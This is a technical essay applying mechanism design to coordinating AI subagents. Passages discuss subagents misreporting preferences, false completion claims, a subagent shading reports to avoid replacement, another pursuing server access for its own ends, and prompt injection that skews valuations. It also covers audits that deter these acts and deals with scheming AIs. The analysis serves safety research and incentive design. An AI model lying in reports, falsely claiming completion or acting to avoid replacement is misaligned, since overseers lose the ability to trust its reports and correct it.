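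The argument works only if valuations can fall just on either side of the point where the outcome switches. Suppose every valuation is a whole number and the coordinator chooses B when there is a tie. The security agent then gets B if it values A at 5 more than B, and gets A if it values A at 6 more. The coordinator can set any price difference from 5 to 6 and still keep the agent honest. *Revenue-Optimal Efficient Mechanism Design* (2025) generalizes Groves's payments to collect as much as possible in such cases while still choosing the best outcome.

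A coordinator may also want something other than the highest welfare. According to a theorem by Kevin Roberts, which Nisan presents, its options are limited if at least three outcomes can win and agents may have any valuations at all. Every truthful mechanism must then be an affine maximizer, which chooses the outcome x with the highest value of

cₓ + Σᵢ kᵢwᵢ(x),

where kᵢ is a fixed weight for each agent and cₓ a fixed bonus for each outcome. For example, the coordinator could give A a bonus of 2 because it is easier to maintain, and A would then win by 22 to 21. If it instead gave the security agent double weight, A would win by 30 to 27. The coordinator must set the weights and bonuses before it sees the reports, and it needs to adjust the payments to match.

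Roberts's theorem therefore rules out some reasonable goals, such as choosing the design that is best for the least satisfied agent. But the theorem doesn't apply when a single number describes each agent's preferences, such as the value of winning an item. Nisan shows that when losers pay nothing, a rule for choosing winners can be truthful as long as raising a bid never turns a winner into a loser. Each winner then has to pay the lowest bid that would still have won.

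### Why payments rarely balance

In the four-design example, the coordinator collects 3 points and the agents keep 18 of the 21 points of welfare. If nobody could use the 3 points, the agents would have been better off with A and no payments, which would have given them 20 points. A coordinator that can use the payments doesn't have this problem, but agents from different companies may insist that any money collected goes back to them.

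Returning the payments to the agents in equal shares would give them a new reason to lie. If all three agents are honest, each gets back 1 point, and the security agent's payoff is 7. If the security agent instead reports a value of 10.9 for A, B still wins by 21 to 20.9, but the speed agent now pays 2.9 and the cost agent 1.9. The security agent's share rises to 1.6 and its payoff to 7.6.

No choice of payments fully solves the problem, as an auction between two agents shows. Suppose each may value an hour at anything from 0 to 1, and let W(w₁, w₂) be the higher of the two reports. By Holmström's result, the payments must belong to Groves's family, so they add up to

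h₁(w₂) + h₂(w₁) − W(w₁, w₂).

If this is always zero, W must be the sum of a term that depends only on w₂ and a term that depends only on w₁. It would follow that

W(1, 1) + W(0, 0) = W(1, 0) + W(0, 1).

But the left side is 1 and the right side is 2. A truthful auction that always gives the hour to the agent that values it more therefore can't always balance its payments. ∎

The coordinator can still return part of the money by giving each agent a rebate that depends only on the others' reports, because such a rebate only changes hᵢ. In the auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, it could give each agent a third of the lower of the other two bids. The rebates would be 4/3, 4/3 and 7/3, which return 5 of the 7 points collected. These rebates can never add up to more than the winner pays. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2013) look for Groves mechanisms that return as much of the money as possible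 without running a deficit.

The surplus can also go to someone who has no stake in the decision and makes no report. A coordinator that serves a single owner can collect it itself.

When agents can refuse to take part, the coordinator may be unable to cover its costs. Nisan shows that the subsidy in the trade of a machine hour is unavoidable if the mechanism is truthful, participation is voluntary and the trade always happens when it raises welfare. Shared projects have a similar problem. Suppose a test environment costs 10 and is worth 5, 4 and 4 to three agents. It is worth building because its total value is 13. The second and third agents' values add up to 8, which is 2 less than the cost, so the first agent pays 2. By the same reasoning, the others pay 1 each. The coordinator collects 4 and has to find the other 6 elsewhere.

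A weaker notion of honesty makes it easier to balance payments. Holmström points to work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, who required only that honesty be an agent's best choice on average when the others are honest too. Payments can then balance exactly, but the coordinator needs to know how likely the various valuations are. As Bergemann and colleagues note, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even under this weaker notion, a trading mechanism can't in general combine the best outcome, honesty, voluntary participation and a balanced budget.

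### The cost of computing the payments

To run the VCG mechanism with n agents, the coordinator must find the best outcome for the whole group and then the best outcome with each agent removed in turn, which makes n + 1 optimizations. With three agents and four designs, this takes a few additions. But if each optimization requires a detailed plan, a coordinator with five subagents has to plan six times.

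In *A Truthful Mechanism Design for Distributed Optimisation Algorithms in Networks*, Zhong and Angeli (2025) have the agents solve the n + 1 problems themselves by exchanging messages. A central authority only selects the outcomes and calculates the payments. No agent has to hand over its whole valuation, but the guarantees of honesty and of the best outcome hold only in the limit, as the agents run the algorithm for longer.

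Even a single optimization can be too large to solve exactly. Thirty subtasks can be assigned to five subagents in about 9 × 10²⁰ ways. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2011) considers auctions in which agents can value any combination of items. Finding the best allocation in these auctions is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing one that comes reasonably close. A coordinator with a large problem will therefore often have to accept an approximate answer. A language model that reads the reports and picks whichever plan looks best is also an approximate optimizer, even when the problem is small.

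### When the optimizer is only approximate

An agent can gain by lying when VCG payments are used with an approximate optimizer. Suppose a coordinator has two machine hours to give out, one in the morning and one in the evening. A training agent needs both and values the pair at 10. An indexing agent values the morning hour at 7, and a testing agent values the evening hour at 6. Welfare is highest, at 13, when the indexing agent gets the morning hour and the testing agent gets the evening hour.

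Suppose the coordinator takes a shortcut and serves the highest bid first. If everyone is honest, the training agent gets both hours. Without it, the other two agents could have had a combined value of 13, so it pays 13 for hours that are worth 10 to it. It would do better to claim that it had no use for the machine.

The indexing agent could gain by lying too. If it claims the morning hour is worth 11, the coordinator serves it first and gives the evening hour to the testing agent. The indexing agent's payment is 4, the difference between the 10 the training agent would have had without it and the 6 the testing agent now gets. The indexing agent's payoff rises from 0 to 3.

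Both lies raise welfare from 10 to 13. Nisan and Ronen explain why. An agent's payoff is still total welfare minus a term it can't affect, so it has a reason to lie only if the lie helps the optimizer find a better outcome. But the agent has to guess what the others will report and where the optimizer will go wrong, and a bad guess can lead to a worse outcome.

Nisan and Ronen give the example of a deliberately bad auction, in which the second-highest bidder wins the item and pays the third-highest price. Alice values the item at $2 million, Bob at $1.7 million and Carol at $1 million. If they are honest, Bob wins and pays $1 million. Alice would gain by bidding below Bob, Bob would then want to bid below Alice, and so on. Nobody has a dominant strategy, and Carol may end up with the item.

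The coordinator can restore truthfulness by fixing a smaller set of outcomes in advance and always finding the best one in that set. *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* (2009) calls such an algorithm maximal in range. The original proof then applies because this is the VCG mechanism with fewer outcomes. For example, the coordinator could always give both hours to the same agent. The training agent would win and pay 7, the next-highest value for the pair. If the indexing agent claimed a value of 11, it would win but pay 10 for something worth 7 to it.

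A language model could therefore still help to choose a plan by drawing up a shortlist before the subagents report their valuations. An ordinary program could then add up the reports for each plan and calculate the payments. The shortlist, like the two finalists in a majority vote, must not depend on the reports.

Restricting the outcomes so that both hours go to one agent reduces welfare from 13 to 10. If the training agent drops out, the indexing agent gets both hours and the evening hour is wasted, although the testing agent wants it. Nisan and Ronen prove that in auctions where agents can value any combination of items, a truthful mechanism with VCG payments that doesn't always find the best allocation will sometimes deny an item to the only agent that wants it. For many problems of minimizing total cost, the outcome of such a mechanism can be arbitrarily far from the best one. These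 are worst cases, so a well-chosen shortlist may still do well in practice.

Nisan and Ronen also propose a way to keep the approximate optimizer. In their second-chance mechanism, each agent reports its valuation and can submit an appeal, which suggests different inputs for the optimizer to try. The coordinator keeps whichever result has the highest welfare according to the original reports. The indexing agent could report its true value of 7 and suggest running the optimizer as if it had bid 11. The coordinator would find the outcome worth 13 and adopt it.

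If the agents are honest, an appeal can't make the outcome worse than the one the optimizer finds on its own. Appeals don't guarantee that honesty is a dominant strategy, since a profitable lie may still exist. But an agent that thinks of one can usually do at least as well by submitting it as an appeal instead. This seems well suited to AI subagents, which could run the optimizer to look for improvements.

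Errors in the valuations weaken the guarantee as well. An agent may find it easier to say which of two outcomes it prefers than to put a number on each. Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, estimate each agent's costs from K such comparisons and then apply VCG payments to the estimates. They assume that an agent's cost is a weighted sum of d known features. With high probability, an agent can gain at most about

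d/√K

by lying, leaving out constants and logarithms. An honest agent might also lose up to this amount by taking part, and the total cost to all the agents may exceed the minimum by up to this amount per agent. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy depends on the number of features, not on the number of possible outcomes. This helps a coordinator with many possible plans, as long as a few features capture what its subagents care about.

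## What counts as a payment to an AI subagent?

The proof that VCG payments make honesty a dominant strategy assumes quasilinear utility, in which one unit of payment cancels exactly one unit of value. A company paying a modest sum of money roughly fits this assumption. It is less clear what a language model could use as payment, or how much value each unit of that payment would cancel.

In the four-design example, honesty gives the security agent a payoff of 6. If it claims that A is worth 12, it gets A, which it values at 10, for a payment of 5, leaving a payoff of 5. But if the agent counts each unit of payment as only half a unit, the payment lowers its payoff by only 2.5, and lying yields 10 − 2.5 = 7.5, which is better than 6.

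Let λ be the loss of value that the agent feels for each unit it pays. Lying is worthwhile when

10 − 5λ > 6,

so the security agent stays honest only if λ is at least 0.8. Minding payments too much also causes trouble. The speed agent pays 2 when B wins and nothing when A wins, so honesty gives it 8 − 2λ, while understating B gives it 5. It therefore lies if λ is above 1.5.

These thresholds depend on the numbers in the example. If the security agent valued A at 10.9 instead of 10, it would lie whenever λ was below 0.98. A coordinator that doesn't know the valuations in advance needs λ to be 1.

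### Agents that weigh payments differently

If λ is constant for each agent, the coordinator can ask each agent how much it would pay for each outcome. A security agent with a λ of one half would pay up to 20 for A and 12 for B. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (Ma, Meir and Parkes, 2018) shows that VCG remains truthful when agents report their willingness to pay. But the security agent gains influence by caring less about payments, so A now wins by 30 to 27 even though B still has the higher welfare.

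The coordinator can't correct for this by watching how agents bid. *Non-quasi-linear Agents in Quasi-linear Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Cole and colleagues, 2020) points out that a buyer who values an item at 1 and has a λ of 1 behaves exactly like a buyer who values it at 100 and has a λ of 100. Whoever determines how much payments matter to each agent therefore determines how much each agent's wishes count.

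Willingness to pay stops working when λ depends on the outcome. Suppose the security agent pays in tokens, and A would take many more tokens to implement than B. Each token it pays might then reduce its value by 2 points under A but only 1 under B. It would pay 2 tokens more for A than for B if B is free, but nothing extra if B costs 4 tokens, so no single list of four numbers can express its willingness to pay.

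Ma and colleagues prove that this is a serious obstacle when there are at least three options. Suppose a coordinator must allow for every quasilinear agent and for even one type of agent like this. It wants a truthful, deterministic mechanism in which every option can win, agents never receive money, and no honest agent ends up worse off than if it got its least favorite option for free. The only such mechanisms are dictatorships in which one agent chooses among the options at fixed prices. As with voting, the problem disappears with only two options.

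The loss may be modest when λ merely rises as an agent spends more. Babaioff and colleagues show that such an agent always has a best reply in which it multiplies all its true values by the same factor. The right factor depends on what the agent ends up paying, and therefore on the other bids, so the agent no longer has a dominant strategy. But when all agents bid this way for several divisible goods in separate second-price auctions, the outcome achieves at least half of the best possible total value, measured by what agents would be willing to pay.

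### Budget limits

An agent with a hard budget can't pay more than it has. Suppose the security agent has a budget of 1 and the coordinator writes off the rest of its bill. Claiming a value of 12 for A then costs the agent 1 instead of 5, and its payoff is 9. In this example, lying is worthwhile with any budget below 4.

If the coordinator instead punishes agents that can't pay, honest agents may suffer. A speed agent with a budget of 1 would owe 2 if B won, so it would do better to understate its value for B and let A win. *Simple combinatorial auctions with budget constraints* (2020) gives a similar example in which an honest bidder wins one of two items at a price above its budget.

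Budgets cause no such trouble in a second-price auction of a single item, where an agent can bid the lower of its value and its budget. With more complicated choices, it matters whether the coordinator knows the budgets. If it doesn't, agents have to report their budgets too, and a truthful mechanism must give agents no reason to lie about either their budgets or their values, as *Monotonicity, Revenue Equivalence and Budgets* (2014) explains. A coordinator knows the token budgets it hands out, but it probably doesn't know how much another company is prepared to spend.

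An agent may also place no value on unspent budget. A subagent told to finish a task within 5,000 tokens gains nothing from finishing with 2,000 to spare, unless someone gives it a use for them. *Truthfulness with Value-Maximizing Bidders* (2016) studies bidders that care about what they win but not what they save. If the security agent had a budget of 5 and no other use for it, it would be willing to spend all of it on A, for a payoff of 10 instead of 6.

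The coordinator also has a budget when it buys work from agents. *Budget Feasible Mechanisms* (2010) describes a case with n equally useful workers, one of whom costs the entire budget while the others cost very little. Under VCG, the coordinator hires the n − 1 cheap workers and pays each the entire budget. With five workers, it would owe four times its budget.

### Four possible payments

The table compares four things that a coordinator could charge or give.

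| Payment | Does the agent act on it? | Do budget limits matter? | Who sets the weights between agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money to the owner | If the owner's instructions or code make it do so | Yes | The owners, by how much they are willing to spend |
| Compute or tokens | If it needs them for its goal | Yes, and the last tokens matter most | Whoever allocates the budgets |
| Credits for later priority | If it or its owner will use them | Yes | Whoever sets the starting balances |
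| Training reward | Only through training | Only if training caps the reward | The designer of the training |

**Money.** The theory applies most directly when an agent's owner receives the bill, because the owner then has a reason to make the agent bid honestly, for example by having an ordinary program submit the bid. Promising money to the model itself may not motivate it. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and solving sudokus. Telling the models that correct answers earned money had no detectable effect on their accuracy.

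*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) found the same in 240 runs with two models and 60 tasks. Su argues that something counts as an incentive only if it changes what an agent can do or gain and the agent uses it when deciding. A bonus that exists only as a sentence in a prompt fails this test.

These results don't show that models ignore payoffs. An accuracy test can detect an effect of money only if the model would otherwise perform below its ability, and in Belotti and colleagues' study the models already solved four of the eight tasks at least 90% of the time. A payment for honesty has to change which report an agent chooses. Malenfant tested something closer to this in the hazard game, where GPT-5.6 Sol followed its payoff and Claude Fable 5 often didn't. Truthfulness in a VCG auction also depends on the model, according to *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026).

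A visible balance doesn't guarantee that an agent will try to increase it. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes a system in which agents drop out when their balance reaches zero but don't adjust their behavior to earn more. This selection could still favor agents that happen to make profitable reports, but it gives no individual agent a reason to be honest.

**Compute.** Tokens are more promising because an agent can use them. In Su's experiment, a policy that allocated computing resources to the agents raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This shows that compute helps agents do their work, but not that they would change a report to get more of it.

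Tokens also rarely have a constant value. For example, suppose that quality follows the formula in Sreenivas and Larson's model, with a maximum of 10, and reaches 63% of that maximum after 1,000 tokens. Losing 500 tokens then lowers quality by about 2.4 points for an agent with 1,000 tokens, but by only about 0.12 for an agent with 4,000. The same payment matters about 20 times as much to the first agent. Token payments are therefore close to quasilinear only when they are small compared with what an agent holds.

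An agent must also know roughly what tokens are worth to it. In *BAGEN* (2026), models estimated the budget a task needed or declared it impossible, so that hopeless runs could be stopped early. On one search benchmark, GPT-5.2's estimates stopped none of the 41 runs that failed. An agent that can't tell when a task exceeds its budget will struggle to judge what that budget is worth.

A coordinator could charge agents in credits, which are points that give priority on later tasks. Ma and colleagues cite such schemes as a case where quasilinear utility can fail, because points can't easily be exchanged for anything else. If a point is worth 1 when used and the security agent expects a 50% chance of using it, the agent's λ is 0.5, and it lies as in the opening example. It stays honest only if that chance is at least 80%. Credits have no value to a subagent that exists for one task, unless its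 owner or a successor inherits them.

A designer can subtract the payment from the subagent's training reward, which makes the reward quasilinear by construction. Training then makes higher-reward reports more frequent. But a deployed model whose weights no longer change receives no reward while it works. It may have learned to report honestly, or only to do something that looked honest in training.

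### Payments as reward design

When the designer controls the rewards, mechanism design is close to the design of reward functions for teams of learning agents. In the simplest Groves mechanism, each agent's payoff is the welfare of the whole group, which engineers would recognize as a shared team reward.

The Clarke payment subtracts the best the others could have done without the agent. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a similar idea for learning agents in the late 1990s. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* defines a difference utility as

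G(z) − D(z₋ᵢ),

where G is the group's performance, z is everyone's actions, and D can be any function of the other agents' actions. As in the VCG proof, agent i can't change the second term, so it can raise its own reward only by raising the group's.

In Wolpert and Tumer's best-known version, the second term is the group's performance with agent i's action removed and everything else unchanged. Suppose three subagents each choose one of three sources to search, and the group earns a point for every different source. If two pick the same source, each gets a reward of 0, because removing either one would not lower the group's score. Either could get 1 by switching to the unused source.

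Clarke's term differs slightly because it is calculated as if the other agents could choose again. The other two could have covered two sources on their own, so the term always subtracts 2. A duplicating agent again gains 1 by switching, because the group's score rises from 2 to 3.

Subtracting a term that an agent can't affect from its reward doesn't change its best choice, but it can make that choice much easier to learn. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* tested this on agents that learned which night to go to a bar. With the shared team reward, they took five times as long to reach the best result as with the subtraction in one version, and more than 30 times as long in another, because each agent's effect on the reward was hard to distinguish from the effects of everyone else's choices.

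### When does a designer need to ask?

If one designer sets every subagent's reward, there may be no private preferences to report. The owner in the four-design example could reward all three subagents for the welfare of the group instead of giving each its own goal. The subagents would still know things the coordinator doesn't, such as how easy each design is to attack, but they would have no reason to hide them. Separate instructions can help them look for different problems, as long as no subagent's reward depends on winning the argument.

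When subagents have separate owners, the coordinator can't choose what those owners want. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (2024) considers advertisers who want to influence the text that a language model writes. Each advertiser has its own reward function for possible replies, so the designer has to elicit their preferences. Plain VCG is impractical because finding the exact best reply or model is too hard. Payments are most clearly useful in this setting because the advertisers have money and care about it.

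Goals left over from training also create private preferences, and these are harder to design for because a designer who doesn't know what a model wants can't be sure that it wants the payment. *Mechanism design for goal-seeking agents* describes a hypothetical case in which several chatbots jointly control a conversation and some may secretly want to deceive the user. It considers whether a bidding process could make each chatbot reveal how much it values every possible next step. VCG would work if the chatbots valued the payments.

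In an early experiment described in *Making deals with AIs*, Finlinson and West (2025) offered 14 models a share of $100 for reporting evidence that they were misaligned. Only 6 of the 70 runs produced such a report. Gemini 2.0 Flash asked for its share to fund tests of its own biases, and Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for donations to alignment research. These requests might reflect real preferences, or just what a helpful assistant would be expected to say. Gemini 2.5 Pro also pointed out in one report that paying more for compelling evidence encourages a model to exaggerate. The Clarke payment avoids this problem because it never pays an agent for how impressive its report is.

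### Does VCG fail when prompts change preferences?

Dongxin Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, claims that VCG fails for language models even if they care about payments. A prompt can reverse a model's preferences, and the thesis presents a theorem that, for any payments, some choice of prompts gives at least one agent a reason to lie. The proof has a sign error, and the theorem is false for the Clarke payment.

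In the proof, an agent prefers outcome a to outcome b under its actual prompt, but would prefer b under another prompt. The coordinator chooses a if the agent reports honestly, and b if it reports the valuation it would have had under the other prompt. Let D be how much the agent prefers a to b under its actual prompt, and let α be how much the other agents prefer a to b in total.

The thesis defines an agent's payment as the other agents' welfare when it is present minus their welfare when it is absent. This is the Clarke payment with its sign reversed. The formula is correct for money the agent receives, which is how *Endogenous shareholding auctions* (2026) uses it, but the thesis subtracts it from the agent's utility as if it were a charge. The mistake is easy to spot because the thesis's payments are never positive, whereas Clarke payments are never negative when values are nonnegative,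 as *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (2026) notes.

With the reversed sign, an agent that lies loses D but pays α less, so it gains α − D. The thesis then chooses the other agents' valuations so that α is larger than D. With the correct sign, the agent loses D and pays α more, so its gain is

−(D + α).

This can't be positive. The coordinator chose a when the agent was honest, so a's total welfare must be at least as high as b's, and the difference between the two totals, D + α, must be at least zero.

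Suppose D is 1 and α is 2, so that a is better both for the agent and for the others as a group. The thesis's rule pays the agent 2 for imposing a loss of 2 on the others, so lying leaves it 1 better off. The Clarke payment charges the agent 2 for the same harm, so lying leaves it 3 worse off. The other prompt doesn't affect these results, because once an agent has a valuation, reporting the one it would have had under different instructions is just another false report.

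### Which valuation is the true one?

The VCG mechanism rewards an agent for reporting its true valuation, but a prompt can change that valuation. This is a different problem from the one in the theorem. Suppose the security agent values B at 6 under one prompt and at 4 under another. B wins by 21 to 20 under the first, and A wins by 20 to 19 under the second. The agent reports honestly both times, but the second prompt leads to the same result that the agent got by lying in the original example.

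If the owner wrote the prompt and bears the payment, it is natural to count the owner's valuation. The owner then gains nothing by exaggerating A's importance in the prompt. For example, an owner's real values might be 10 and 6, but the prompt leads the security agent to believe that A is worth 12. If the agent reports this honestly, the owner ends up with 5 instead of 6, just as if the agent had lied.

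This protection disappears if someone else can change the prompt. An attacker might hide an instruction in a document that the agent reads, or the coordinator might phrase its question so that one design sounds dangerous. The agent would then honestly report a valuation that its owner doesn't share, and the owner would have to pay. The coordinator should therefore set the wording of its questions in advance, and the owner should be able to check the valuation before it becomes binding.

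It is unclear how often prompts reverse preferences in practice. *The Deterministic Horizon* estimates the chance at 1.5% to 3.1% for four older models, including GPT-4, based on games. A close decision like the one between A and B can also change without any reversal. In the example above, the agent prefers A under both prompts.

### Aims outside the mechanism

VCG accounts only for the payments and the outcomes on the coordinator's list, but an agent may also care about what its report leads to later. Suppose the coordinator replaces any subagent that seems too attached to one design, and the security agent values staying in place at 3. If it could avoid replacement by reporting a value of 8 for A instead of its true value of 10, it would gain 3 by lying, because B would still win and the agent would still pay nothing.

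An agent's report affects its own payment only by changing the outcome, so many false reports leave the agent as well off as an honest one. Even a slight interest in something outside the mechanism can then lead the agent to prefer a false report. The coordinator could reduce the problem by promising not to use the reports for anything else, provided the agent has reason to believe the promise.

Sometimes the outside aim gives an agent a reason to want a particular outcome. Suppose design A would give the security agent access to a server, which is worth 100 to it for its own purposes. It can report that value honestly, win and pay 5. The mechanism has worked as intended, but because it doesn't screen preferences, it has counted the agent's unwanted goal as part of the group's welfare. To prevent this, the coordinator would have to exclude A in advance or limit how much the agent's valuation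 can count, and a limit would again give the agent a reason to report strategically.

How far payments can outweigh such aims depends on what the agent wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that some unintended preferences take little to satisfy, and that refusing to satisfy them needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers more ambitious systems that are too weak to have a good chance of taking over. They might accept compensation for helping make later AIs safe, but only if they believe humans will keep their promise to pay. An agent that expected to get what it wanted without the coordinator's help would have no such reason to accept payment. Its λ would be close to zero, and no finite Clarke payment computed from the other agents' reports would reliably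 keep it honest.

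## Can subagents be made to report progress and quality honestly?

A report on progress or quality differs from a report of preferences because the information in it affects what the work is worth to other agents. When the security agent said what design B was worth to it, its answer didn't affect what B was worth to the speed agent. But if a subagent knows that its code is faulty, that knowledge affects what the code is worth to everyone who has to use it. Economists call such values interdependent, and the proof that VCG payments make honesty a dominant strategy doesn't cover them.

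Suppose a coding agent has finished a module, and the coordinator must either ship it or send it back for rework. Shipping is worth 4 to the coding agent whether or not the module works. It is worth 6 to an integration agent if the module is sound and −10 if it is faulty. Only the coding agent knows whether the module is sound. Rework is worth 0 to both. The coordinator should therefore ship a sound module, for a total welfare of 10, and send back a faulty one, since shipping it would yield −6. The table shows what happens under VCG when the module is faulty.

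| Coding agent's report | Decision | Integration agent's value, judging by the report | Clarke payment | Coding agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty (honest) | Rework | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound (false) | Ship | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The coding agent does 10 points of harm and pays nothing, because the coordinator calculates the harm from the coding agent's own report. The VCG proof assumed that agent i couldn't affect the values the coordinator used for the others. The simplest Groves mechanism would do even worse here, paying the coding agent 6 for a benefit that the integration agent never receives.

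### What payments based on reports can't do

The coordinator could charge the coding agent exactly 4 for shipping. The agent would then be indifferent between shipping and not shipping, so it would have no reason to lie. But this works only if the coordinator knows that shipping is worth 4 to the agent. If the value could be anything from 0 to 8, an agent with a value above 4 would always say "sound", and one with a value below 4 would always say "faulty". The module's quality doesn't affect what the agent wants, so payments that depend only on reports give it no reason to reveal that quality.

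*Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2001) proves a general version of this result for agents with quasilinear utility and private information that is statistically independent between agents. If an agent has information that matters to the choice and affects others but not itself, no mechanism can both make honesty each agent's best choice and always choose the option with the highest welfare. This holds even if honesty only has to be best on average when the others are honest, and even if the coordinator can spend any amount of money.

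The problem usually remains even when the information affects the agent that holds it. Suppose a coding agent has tested two designs, A and B. Each extra point of quality in either design raises the agent's own value for that design by 1, but it raises the group's total by 3 for A and by 2 for B. If both designs turn out one point better than expected, the group's preference shifts by 1 towards A, but the agent's preference between them stays the same, so it has no reason to report the improvement.

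To avoid this, the ratio of the agent's own gains (here 1 to 1) must equal the ratio of the group's gains (here 3 to 2). Jehiel and Moldovanu call this the congruence condition. It holds when nobody's information affects anyone else, or when it affects everyone equally. Otherwise it holds only by coincidence.

The condition is much easier to meet if a single number summarizes everything an agent knows. If the options are ranked by how much their value rises with that number, the ranking must be the same for the agent and the group, but the ratios between the increases need not match. Suppose a module of quality s is worth s to the coding agent and 2s − 12 to the integration agent. Total welfare is 3s − 12, so the coordinator should ship when s is at least 4. If it charges the coding agent 4 for shipping, the agent's gain from shipping is s − 4, which is at least zero in exactly those cases.

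The assumption of independent information may not hold for subagents that run on the same model and read the same files. Jehiel and Moldovanu regard this assumption as their most restrictive, and they cite mechanisms that avoid the problem by using correlated information. But those mechanisms may require unlimited payments, which makes them hard to use with AI agents.

### Paying once the results are known

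If the coordinator can wait, it can also make payments after the agents have seen what the outcome is worth to them. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, showed that honesty and the best outcome are then compatible. In the example, the coordinator would pay the coding agent whatever shipping turned out to be worth to the integration agent. The coding agent would get 4 − 10 = −6 for shipping a faulty module, 0 for admitting the fault, and 10 for shipping a sound module.

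This moves the problem to the integration agent, which has to report how things turned out. Its report affects only the coding agent's payment, so it neither gains nor loses by lying. A slight wish to make a rival look bad, or a small bribe, would be enough to make it lie. If the coordinator tied the integration agent's own payment to the report, the agent would have a reason to slant it.

Agents may also refuse to take part. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives an example of a two-party trade in which a generalized version of this mechanism never guarantees voluntary participation.

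A coordinator can often measure the result itself, for instance by running the integrated code, so it doesn't need a second report from the subagent. Nisan and Ronen, in *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, call this a mechanism with verification. In their problem, a coordinator assigns tasks to machines whose speeds it doesn't know, and pays them after seeing how long the work took. They found a mechanism that always produces the best schedule but needs an exponential amount of computation, and a fast, nearly optimal one for a special case.

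*Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) applies the idea to agents that may fail even when they try. Each agent privately knows its cost and its chance of success. If the coordinator hires whoever claims the highest chance and pays a fixed fee for success, an agent with no costs will always claim it is certain to succeed. Paying by results is therefore not enough to ensure honest reports, because the size of the payment also matters.

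Suppose a task is worth 100 to the coordinator if someone completes it.

| | Cost of trying | Chance of success | Expected welfare if hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 20 | 90% | 70 |
| Agent 2 | 10 | 60% | 50 |

The coordinator hires Agent 1 and pays it the value of the result minus 50, the expected yield from hiring Agent 2 instead. Agent 1 receives 50 if it succeeds and owes 50 if it fails, so the coordinator ends up with 50 either way. Agent 1 receives 40 on average, which leaves it 20 after its costs.

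Agent 2 could win the task by claiming to be certain of success. Because Agent 1 would have yielded 70, Agent 2 would then receive 30 for success and owe 70 for failure. With its true 60% chance of success, it would lose 20 on average. The payment depends on the actual result, so the false claim changes who gets the task but not how likely the winner is to be paid.

This becomes harder when the tasks are worth more together than separately. Porter and colleagues prove that with at least two agents and two tasks, no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the best assignment, and ensure that neither honest agents nor the coordinator expect to lose money. A coordinator willing to risk a loss can keep the other properties. But if some tasks also depend on others, as when a tester has to wait for a coder, honesty can be each agent's best choice only if the others are honest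 too, even if the coordinator accepts that risk.

Agents can also suffer large losses through bad luck, like the 50 that Agent 1 owes one time in ten. If the coordinator can check agents' costs afterwards, it can avoid this by reimbursing those costs and adding a small bonus that depends on the result. It still keeps almost all of the expected welfare.

### How often to audit a claim of completion

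Checking every result may cost too much, so a coordinator may prefer to audit a random sample. Suppose a subagent has failed at a task, and claiming success would bring it a gain of g. The coordinator audits the claim with probability ε, and an audit always reveals the truth. An agent caught lying gets nothing and pays a penalty L. Admitting failure is worth 0. A false claim therefore has an expected payoff of

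(1 − ε)g − εL,

and honesty is at least as good when

L ≥ g(1 − ε)/ε.

At an audit rate of 5%, the penalty must be at least 19 times the gain. If audits catch only half of the false claims they examine, the effective rate is 2.5%, and the penalty must be at least 39 times the gain.

Penalties this large may not be possible for an AI subagent. A subagent that exists for only one task has no later income to lose, and its owner may have agreed to pay only a limited amount. If M is the largest penalty available, the condition becomes that the audit rate must be at least g/(g + M).

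| Largest available penalty | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|
| 19g | 5% |
| 4g | 20% |
| g | 50% |
| Only the loss of the gain itself | 100% |

Rewards can partly replace penalties. If the coordinator pays a bonus B whenever an audit confirms an admission of failure, the condition becomes ε(L + B) ≥ (1 − ε)g. With no penalty and 5% audits, the bonus would have to be 19g. An agent would then expect 0.95g for admitting failure and g for finishing the job, so it would do better to fail and admit it if finishing took effort worth more than 0.05g to the agent.

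The coordinator can also reduce what a subagent gains from a false claim. *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation* (Li and Qiu, 2026) studies candidates who can spend effort to inflate a signal of their merit when oversight is weak. Suppose selection is worth 1 and each unit of inflation lowers a candidate's payoff by 2. A candidate who is 0.1 short of a strict cutoff then gains 0.8 by inflating. If the chance of selection instead rises by at most 0.2 for every 0.1 of signal, inflating gains nothing. Selecting by chance means the coordinator will sometimes pick a slightly worse candidate, but Li and Qiu find that randomizing among middling candidates is worthwhile in large groups if the coordinator also cares about the effort that candidates waste.

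A coordinator that expects honest claims has an incentive to skip the audits, because they cost money and find nothing. Having an ordinary program draw the random sample helps prevent this. The calculation also assumes that agents weigh the penalty against the gain, but many of the false completion claims described earlier seem to come from habit. An audit can still catch those claims, though the threat of one may not prevent them.

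### Scoring a stated probability

When a subagent says it is 70% sure that its answer is right, a single audit can't show whether it was honest, since honest forecasters are sometimes wrong. The coordinator can use a proper scoring rule, a reward for forecasts whose expected value is highest when the forecaster states its real belief. A common one is the Brier score. For a report r, it pays

S(r, y) = 1 − (r − y)²,

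where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the agent's real belief is q, its expected score is

1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)².

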